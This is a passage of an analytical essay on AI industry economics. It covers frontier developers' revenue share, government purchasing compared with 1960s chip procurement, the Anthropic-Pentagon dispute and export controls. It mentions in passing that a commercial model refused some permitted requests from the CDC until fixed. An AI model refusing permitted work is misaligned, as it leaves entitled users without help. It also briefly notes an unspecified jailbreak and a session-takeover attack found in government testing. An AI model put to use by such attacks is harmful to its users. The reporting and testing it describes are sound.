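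Anthropic and OpenAI also sell applications themselves, so the 89 per cent includes revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions and Claude Code as well as from tokens sold to Cursor. The figure shows that companies with their own frontier models get most of this revenue, but it doesn't separate what customers pay for the model from what they pay for the product around it.

The figure also double-counts whatever the smaller start-ups pay the two developers for models. The 32 smaller start-ups had combined annualised revenue of about $8.8 billion. If they paid $5 billion of that to the two developers, customers outside the group spent about $75 billion. The smaller start-ups would have received 12 per cent of that spending but kept only 5 per cent after paying for their models. So 89 per cent is close to the share of customer spending that goes directly to the two developers, but it understates the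 share they end up with.

However, both developers pass some of their revenue to cloud companies, and neither was keeping much of the rest. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that together they were burning more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. Much of the money went to data centre owners and chipmakers. Some of the value never appears as revenue, because a customer that pays $200 for work worth $1,000 keeps the difference.

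The share is also not stable. The two developers' combined run rate reached $105 billion in August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The other start-ups would have needed about $13 billion between them to keep their 11 per cent. The sale of Cursor makes comparisons harder. Sacra estimates that Cursor had nearly half of the smaller companies' revenue in May, so removing it from the list would raise the two developers' share to about 94 per cent even if no customer changed supplier.

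Developers may not keep their revenue if they stop improving their models. Nicolas notes that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, and argues that a developer can earn good money only by staying ahead. Application companies speed this up when they send routine work to cheap models. 许超 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that total demand for tokens grew about 18-fold between December 2025 and September 2026, while demand for high-margin frontier models grew only half as fast.

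## What governments buy

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg credited large buyers, including the US Defense Department, with starting a technology's growth. The integrated circuit is the best-documented case and the strongest precedent for the view that governments could lead AI development as customers.

### The first buyer of computer chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby demonstrated a working one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor soon worked out how to manufacture them in quantity. Companies were slow to buy them. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using integrated circuits in its new 360 computers, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation history of the industry.

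According to the economist John Tilton, the US government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962 and more than half of those sold in each year until 1966.

| Year | Total sales | Sales to the US government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
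| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, also gives a series with a lower share for 1965 (55 per cent) but the same trend. By 1978 the government's share was 10 per cent. Government spending rose nearly thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, so the share fell only because private demand grew even faster.

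The average price of a chip fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, largely because manufacturers learned by making them. Mowery cites Tilton's finding that costs fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time the total number of these early devices made doubled. Judging by average prices, manufacturers sold about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968, so total production doubled at least ten times. Ten doublings would reduce a $50 price to between $1.40 and $5.40, a range that includes the actual 1968 price.

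The government paid for the expensive part of this learning. By the end of 1965, it had bought $111 million of the $140 million worth of chips sold. A company that placed its first order in 1968 paid less than a twentieth of the 1962 price.

In 1962, NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. These decisions led to large-scale production of the chips. The Computer History Museum's *1962* records that the Apollo computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in all. By 1965, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest user.

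These purchases worked because the government bought first, when a chip cost many times as much as the separate transistors it replaced. Slomovic reports that in the middle and late 1950s the armed forces also paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices, which gave companies a reason to enter the field. The government's specifications were also demanding but clear, because they responded to failures in existing equipment. In 1952, vacuum tubes kept about 60 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working properly. The military wanted parts that were lighter, used less power and withstood heat and radiation.

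Military buyers also insisted on a second manufacturer for each chip, in case the first one failed to deliver. To get the order, a company therefore had to share its design and enough of its production methods for a competitor to make an identical part. This spread knowledge through the industry before anyone knew which approach would win.

The government was much better at setting the goal than at choosing the method. The Army spent $26 million on one method of shrinking electronics, and the Navy and the Air Force backed others, but none of these was the integrated circuit. Kilby worked without government money, but his employer knew that the military would pay for a small, reliable circuit. Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize.

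A government order can matter even when it is a minority of sales. In the 1950s, IBM expected to sell 250 units of its Model 650 computer, 50 of them to the federal government, and those 50 expected sales influenced its decision to begin full-scale development. IBM eventually sold 1,800 units.

### How a government buys a frontier model

A small business can start using a frontier model in an afternoon with a credit card, but a government agency first has to establish that the service is safe for its data. In the United States, civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, a programme that assesses a cloud service's security once so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. The Pentagon uses its own impact levels. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Top-secret networks have separate rules. After these checks,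 an official at the agency still has to authorise the particular system.

The agency also needs a contract vehicle, an agreement that sets terms for later orders. For its 2025 purchases of frontier AI, the Pentagon used prototype agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) describes the developers as competing for task orders, the pieces of work an agency requests. A developer that has signed an agreement may therefore receive little or no work.

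Agencies often buy through a company that already has the required approvals. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, on Amazon's secure cloud. The arrangement spared Anthropic from building a classified data centre. It also gave Palantir and Amazon a share of the business and put them between Anthropic and the agencies using Claude.

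On a classified network, the model runs on servers with no connection to the public internet. Staff have to bring in each new version and get it approved, so an intelligence analyst may be using an older model than a bank clerk. The developer also sees less of how people use the model. Developers learn a good deal from watching ordinary customers' work, so this weakens one of the main ways a customer can influence the next model.

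The Pentagon has tried to keep some of this exchange going by contract. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) examines more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained by suing the government. All four agreements from 2025 provide for the developer and the military to exchange data. This could give AI developers the kind of detailed feedback from military customers that helped chipmakers in the 1960s. Heavy redactions make it hard to tell how much useful information has passed in either direction.

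Governments also take much longer to change supplier than an application company like Cursor does. The Pentagon's fast-tracked move of classified AI workloads off Anthropic was still under way in September, about half a year after the two fell out over contract terms (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Ceilings and money spent

The Pentagon made its best-known purchases of frontier AI in the summer of 2025. OpenAI received an award in June, and the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) on 14 July (CDAO, 2025). Each award was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat.

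The Pentagon was also buying advice. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes contract wording under which the developers would hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about their own future models, with the stated aim of avoiding strategic surprise. At least in that part of the contract, the Pentagon was following the technology, since it was paying to learn what was coming next.

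The four ceilings add up to $800 million, the most the Pentagon could pay if it took up all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025). When it made the award to OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million, about 1 per cent of that award's ceiling. Companies have little reason to stress the difference between the ceiling and the amount committed, though Kelly (2025), a vice-president of Google's public-sector business, did call Google's award a "$200 million-ceiling contract".

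Even the full amount would be a small share of these developers' revenue. If the Pentagon had paid OpenAI all $200 million in 2025, the payment would have been about 1.5 per cent of the company's revenue that year. The same payment to Anthropic would have been 4.3 per cent of its revenue in 2025, but less than 0.6 per cent of its revenue in the year to September 2026.

Agencies across the federal government have committed less money to AI contracts than the contracts' ceilings allow. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* compares the money agencies had obligated, meaning legally committed, with the potential value of their AI contracts.

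| Year | Money obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Obligations under federal AI contracts grew about 28-fold between 2022 and 2026, while the contracts' potential value grew about 260-fold. Judging government demand by announced awards therefore exaggerates its growth. These contracts also cover far more than frontier models, and can include older kinds of machine learning and the consultants who install them.

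Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for frontier models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced that OpenAI would supply its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

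The developers probably offered these prices in the hope that officials would come to depend on the tools and agencies would pay a normal price when the offers ended. They weren't selling for the immediate revenue, and in the meantime other customers and investors covered the cost of serving the government.

Later purchases reached many more people. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave about three million military and civilian staff access to AI, starting with Google's Gemini. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their systems on classified networks. By September, Vincent reports, it was also starting to use frontier models tuned for the military.

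If the Pentagon bought a seat for each of its three million potential users at $25 a month, the price of a business seat at Anthropic, it would spend $900 million a year. That would be a large contract for any developer, although the two leading developers together earned about that much every three days in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon could also negotiate a much lower price for so many seats.

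### Purchases in Britain and China

Agreements between a country and a developer often involve less buying than their announcements suggest. In July 2025 the British government signed a memorandum with OpenAI about using AI in public services and building data centres, but it committed neither side to spend anything. A modest purchase followed in October, when the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 of its staff. At $25 a month each, the accounts would cost about $750,000 a year.

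Britain's technology secretary and Sam Altman had reportedly discussed a much larger deal, which would have given every UK resident the paid version of ChatGPT at a cost of up to £2 billion, though the minister is said never to have taken the idea very seriously. If that sum was for one year, it works out at about £29 per resident, a small fraction of the normal subscription price. The deal would have made the British state one of OpenAI's largest customers, but the users would have been private individuals, so it would mostly have added to consumer demand.

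In China the state matters more as a buyer. Published tenders for projects based on large language models came to roughly 6.5 billion yuan (about $900 million) in 2024, across some 1,500 projects. Many of the buyers were state-owned banks, telephone companies and energy companies, which want much the same from a model as private firms do. The totals also include servers and installation work, so the model developers received only part of the money.

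Government sales may pay for little of a frontier model's development, even at Z.ai, which has made them central to its strategy. The company earned about $27 million in the first half of 2025, about 85 per cent of it from installing models on customers' own equipment, the arrangement government bodies tend to prefer. Some of those customers were private companies, but even if all of them had been public bodies, their payments would have equalled only about an eighth of the $183 million Z.ai spent on computing for development in those six months. Investors had to supply most of the rest.

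### Models made for government

AI products labelled "government" differ from their commercial versions in several ways, and some use the same model. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI introduced in January 2025, lets an agency run OpenAI's ordinary models in its own part of Microsoft's cloud. The agency controls its data and access, but the model has the same abilities as the commercial one. Dawn's *US defence department awards contracts to Google, Musk's xAI* describes Grok for Government as a suite of xAI products that included Grok 4, the company's latest general model at the time.

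Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025, differs more. Anthropic said these models refuse less often when an authorised user gives them classified material. It also said they are better at reading intelligence documents, understanding languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting data about cyberattacks. A developer can make most of these changes in post-training, starting from a model it has already built for everyone else, so government demand in this case affects the last and cheapest part of development.

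The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a version of its AI with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in a document that expanded the 2025 agreement. OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it.

There is some doubt about whether the document is the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for such a model. The accounts differ on whether it got a contractual promise, and a redacted document can't show how any model behaves.

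Refusal is one of the few model features on which military customers and banks clearly differ. A bank usually doesn't mind if a model refuses to help plan an air strike, but a military customer may need that help. For most other work, such as summarising documents or fixing software, governments benefit from what developers already build for businesses.

### How AI differs from the early chip market

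Frontier models had other buyers before the US government. By the time of the Pentagon's awards, OpenAI had been selling access to its models for five years, and programmers were already spending heavily on coding agents. In 1962, by contrast, all chip sales came from government orders.

The government has generally not paid a premium either. A price of $1 per agency is the opposite of the premium the Air Force offered chipmakers. The Pentagon's contract ceilings are higher, but they cover custom work by the developers' engineers as well as use of the models, so they don't imply a high price per token. Even a premium would probably lead to less general progress than it did in the 1960s. Chipmakers learned to make chips more cheaply as they produced more of them, whereas a developer learns comparatively little about training a better model by serving more tokens to the Pentagon.

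Government specifications are demanding, but most concern security. Running a model without an internet connection and controlling who can read its output take a lot of engineering. Hospitals or banks may later benefit from that work, but it doesn't make the model better at reasoning. In contrast, the military required chips to be reliable and small, the same qualities that made integrated circuits useful to everyone.

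Fields with few private buyers are exceptions. An intelligence agency may be the only customer willing to pay for a model that understands a rare dialect, or for one that can plan an attack on a foreign computer network. In those fields a government could still buy first and pay a high price. Planning a network attack overlaps with ordinary coding ability, though, so a government would get much of what it wanted from a model built for programmers.

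The Pentagon's AI buying most resembles the chip buying of the 1960s in its use of several suppliers. It made four awards in 2025 and reached agreements with seven companies in 2026, which protects it if one supplier fails or leaves. But a second manufacturer of a chip had to make an identical part, so it had to learn how the first one made it, whereas OpenAI and Google can both supply the Pentagon without showing each other how they build their models.

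AI therefore looks more like the chip industry around 1980 than in 1962. By the 1970s, chips built to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, and large manufacturers had lost interest in the military, a small customer with unusual demands. The Pentagon responded in 1980 with a programme to develop very fast chips for military use. Mowery reports that it was supposed to take six years and a little over $200 million but took ten years and nearly $900 million. Slomovic, writing while the programme was still running, found that its first phase had met its technical goals. Mowery, writing two decades later, judges that the programme failed to meet its objectives and showed how little influence the government had in a market dominated by commercial buyers.

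The government still bought about a tenth of American integrated circuits shortly before that programme began. It probably accounts for a much smaller share of Anthropic's revenue, a few per cent at most.

### Could secret demand be much larger?

Defence and intelligence agencies may buy far more than the public record shows, because they can keep contracts secret. Biddle reports that the government had released only one document about a developer's work on classified networks, which covered OpenAI, and had yet to release the equivalents for the other companies. Purchases made through contractors and cloud companies are also hard to trace. Intelligence agencies also have vast amounts of text and recorded speech to go through, which uses many tokens.

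But secret sales still count towards a developer's revenue, so Anthropic has to include the money in its accounts even if it leaves out the agency's name. No customer supplied more than 10 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a single secret buyer could have paid it at most about $3.3 billion. Several agencies, or one agency buying through several contractors, could have paid more in total without any one customer exceeding that limit.

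American intelligence agencies would have to spend about $8 billion a year to supply even a tenth of Anthropic's October revenue run rate. Their total budget is roughly $100 billion a year, which also has to cover satellites and tens of thousands of staff. The Pentagon has far more money and could afford $8 billion a year, but that is more than the total Brookings counted as obligated for AI across the federal government.

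Anthropic's break with the Pentagon is another test of whether the military was secretly one of its main sources of income. The military began moving its work to other suppliers in the spring of 2026, yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17.0 billion in the third quarter. The loss of a main source of income should have been visible, although very fast growth elsewhere could have hidden a loss of several hundred million dollars. No comparable test exists for OpenAI, which took over some of the classified work.

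## How governments shape models without buying them

The Pentagon bought little from Anthropic, but its dispute with the company in early 2026 alarmed customers well outside defence, including banks and drug makers. This happened because the Pentagon spends roughly $450 billion a year on contracts, and many of the companies that depend on that money also use AI. Governments can also do things no private customer can, such as forbid a sale or order a developer's foreign employees to stop using its model.

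### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than businesses get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and strikes it without a person making the decision.

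The Pentagon worked under both limits for about two years, and in that time gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and the 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil website, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

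Anthropic's objection was partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, and a model could compile them into a file on each person. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose.

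The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. Elected leaders and their commanders answer for military operations, and the law already limits what they may do. If a supplier adds more limits, an officer may wonder mid-operation whether the software will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

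The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon's fear that Claude would refuse a request mid-operation therefore makes more sense as a worry about how Anthropic trains Claude than about the contract. In the one precedent, a mild case from 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

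### From ultimatum to ban

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until five o'clock on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of it. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

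Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label on social media, adding that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower and excluded it only from supplying national security systems.

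Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the health department, stopped using Claude within days. The government was trying to punish Anthropic for its terms, but some officials still wanted to use its models. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were using it.

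### How the ban reached private customers

After Hegseth's post, defence contractors could believe that the ban was unlawful and still have a financial reason to obey it. For example, an aircraft-parts company might earn $400 million a year from the Pentagon and spend $2 million a year on Claude. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing the defence work would cost it $4 million in expected revenue, twice what it spends on Claude, and switching to a rival model would cost far less than that.

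Read literally, the post also covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military. A complete ban would therefore have cut off Anthropic's computing and nearly half of its sales. None of the three acted as if the ban were complete. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that Microsoft asked the court to temporarily block the government's action and warned that some government suppliers might have no alternative to Anthropic's software.

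The most detailed account of lost business comes from Anthropic's executives, who were trying to persuade a judge that the harm was serious and urgent. Their statements, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard lists from a Reuters report, are a litigant's claims. They named these effects on private and indirect sales:

| Customer | Claimed effect | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | Negotiations disrupted | about $180 million |
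| Partner serving the Food and Drug Administration | Switched to a rival model, ending expected future sales | over $100 million |
| Unnamed customer | Contract paused | $15 million |
| Financial technology company | Contract cut from $10 million to $5 million | $5 million |

More than 100 enterprise customers also contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. They had not necessarily cancelled, and they were a small share of the thousands of businesses that buy from Anthropic. At a hearing in March, the company's lawyer said a drug company had asked to shorten its contract by ten months.

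The amounts in the table add up to about $300 million, and much of that was business Anthropic only hoped to win. But Krishna Rao, the finance chief, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Most of that figure came from a forecast of how other customers would react. Rao said he had adjusted it for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of the ban, but estimating those likelihoods involves a lot of guesswork.

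Still, the estimates show why a company might obey a small buyer. Anthropic expected to lose a little over $150 million in annual revenue from the Pentagon contracts themselves. It feared a total loss of "multiple billions", which is more than 13 times as much if that means at least $2 billion. Anthropic's total sales kept growing, but no one saw the ban's full effect because Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended it on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth's post.

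### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to fight the "supply-chain risk" label in two courts because the Pentagon had applied it under two laws. Both laws let the government exclude a supplier that poses such a risk, but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252, enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
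| Feared act, besides sabotage | to "subvert" a system | to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the Constitution protects. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose "sweeping penalties" on a critic. She pointed out that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after the two announcements on social media. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also found that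 the government should have let Anthropic respond before it acted.

A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quoted Michael saying that the label still applied, including to defence contractors. The separate designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

The appeals court had already shown sympathy for the government in April, when it refused to suspend that designation. Despite the billions Rao had cited, the judges saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They weighed that risk against having courts manage how the military gets AI during an armed conflict.

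In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. In the majority's view, Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task that the Pentagon might need. Anthropic replied that it cannot alter or switch off a deployed model. Katsas answered that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic decides how to train each one. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. On the underlying dispute, the majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (as quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

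Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage" and so should mean something similarly deceptive, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had said that a government that dislikes a model can just not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

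Henderson's warning matters for how developers build models because the majority's reasoning extends to training, although the dispute began with contract wording. A developer that wants military work now has a reason to train fewer refusals into the models it sells to the Pentagon, and perhaps into the general model they are built on. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, which goes further than the exclusion requires.

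On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, Anthropic is still shut out of the Pentagon's systems, but contractors can buy from it for work unrelated to the military.

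### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said the agreement lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but relies on existing laws and policies to rule out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons independently. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its own safety software. These limits sound much like Anthropic's, but they depend more on what the law forbids at the time, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where no law applied. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

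Hegseth had told Amodei in February that other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. The seven companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May signed after Hegseth's order on lawful use, so their contracts presumably contain the clause. Dozens of researchers at two of these companies, OpenAI and Google, disagreed with the Pentagon and wrote to Lin in support of Anthropic, arguing that current AI cannot safely choose lethal targets by itself.

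The Pentagon thus got most of the industry, but not Anthropic, to accept its terms. The pressure clearly affected which companies supply the military and for what uses, but there is little evidence so far that it changed what any developer's next model can do.

### Powers that limit sale or release

An export control can keep a model from everyone, not just from one customer and its contractors, as the supply-chain label did with Claude. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were citizens, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

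The government's concern was a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood that the method could get a model to help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. In a statement quoted by the British radio station LBC, it also argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some force because researchers have found ways around the safeguards of most leading models.

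The government let some American companies use Mythos again on 26 June (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later, after a review, it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers therefore lost Fable for 18 days. The lasting effect may be on later releases, since a developer that has lost access to a new model this way has good reason to show officials its safeguards before releasing another. The order also covered Anthropic's own staff, and because the company's engineers rely heavily on its models, it may have slowed some research there.

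Government testing can change a product without stopping its release. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user. OpenAI reported that the testers found an attack that could take over a user's session about half the time, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix made the agent safer but didn't change the underlying model's abilities.

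Safety laws also act mostly at the release stage. California's SB 53, for example, sets conditions on release but lets developers choose which abilities to build. Such a law could still influence research indirectly, because a developer that must describe its tests publicly has a stronger reason to invest in them.

### Powers that steer research

In early December 2026 the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). It asked that any further work be done by a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Both companies had told the government that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

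The companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks. The NSA's request was not an order, and the agency buys too little from either company for lost sales to explain much of its influence. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued that slowing the research would be a mistake because no one can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If the companies comply, the government will have stopped research that no business customer had asked them to drop.

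Export controls on chips have unintentionally steered AI research. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Nvidia made a version for Chinese customers, the H800, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its 2024 technical report describes at length how its engineers reduced the traffic between chips. The American government wanted to hold Chinese AI back, but its restrictions also gave Chinese engineers a reason to work on efficiency. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American developers could use them too.

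Public research funding is the most deliberate way for governments to steer AI research, and it has worked best when companies weren't interested. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a group led by Geoffrey Hinton in 2004 to study neural networks, which few companies wanted at the time. Today's frontier models build on that work.

A recent example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to work on problems such as nuclear fusion and new materials. Scientists in these fields buy far fewer tokens than programmers, so public money may get them AI tools that the market would supply late or not at all.

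But governments can't match the developers' own spending on general models. Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, cost £225 million, or about $300 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing roughly every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Powers that speed development up

Permits for data centres mainly affect how quickly AI develops. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to offer federal land for them. Faster permits don't steer developers towards particular abilities, because the same data centre can train a model for chemistry or for customer service.

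Local governments can affect when a model is released. In 2024, the company that is now SpaceXAI set up a large data centre in Memphis, where it ran gas turbines before it had an air-pollution permit for them. The county's health department treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need a permit, while environmental groups argued that the law required one. The company trained Grok 3 at the site and released it in February 2025, more than four months before the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. If the county had made the company wait for the permit, Grok 3 would probably have come out later.

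## How customer demand becomes a training target

Customers can affect what a new model is good at, because a developer can turn customers' work into training exercises, whereas permits and safety laws mostly affect when the model comes out. But the developer decides which work to use, and a customer's need can change a lot between the first complaint and the finished model.

### From a complaint to a new model

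Suppose a wholesaler complains that a model misses duplicate invoices. The complaint has to get through six steps before a new model does better.

| Step | Who decides | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records and complaints | The developer's product and sales staff | Work that customers never tried to give the model |
| Choice of priority tasks | Executives and heads of research | Needs of customers who pay little |
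| Building of tests and training environments | The developer's staff and outside contractors | Anything a program can't score |
| Post-training | Researchers | Tasks the current model always or never gets right |
| Trial with selected customers | The customers the developer invites | Problems that only other customers have |
| Release | Executives, sometimes under pressure from officials | Faults that appear only once millions of people use the model |

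OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers not to train on their data without permission, but may train on a consumer's chats unless the consumer opts out. Some API customers can also arrange for OpenAI to store none of their data, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that introduced OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026.

The highest-paying customers show the developer the least of their work. A developer can count the tokens a bank uses and listen to its complaints, but it can't train its next model on the bank's spreadsheets. It has to make similar spreadsheets or pay someone else to make them.

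### A spreadsheet job as a scored exercise

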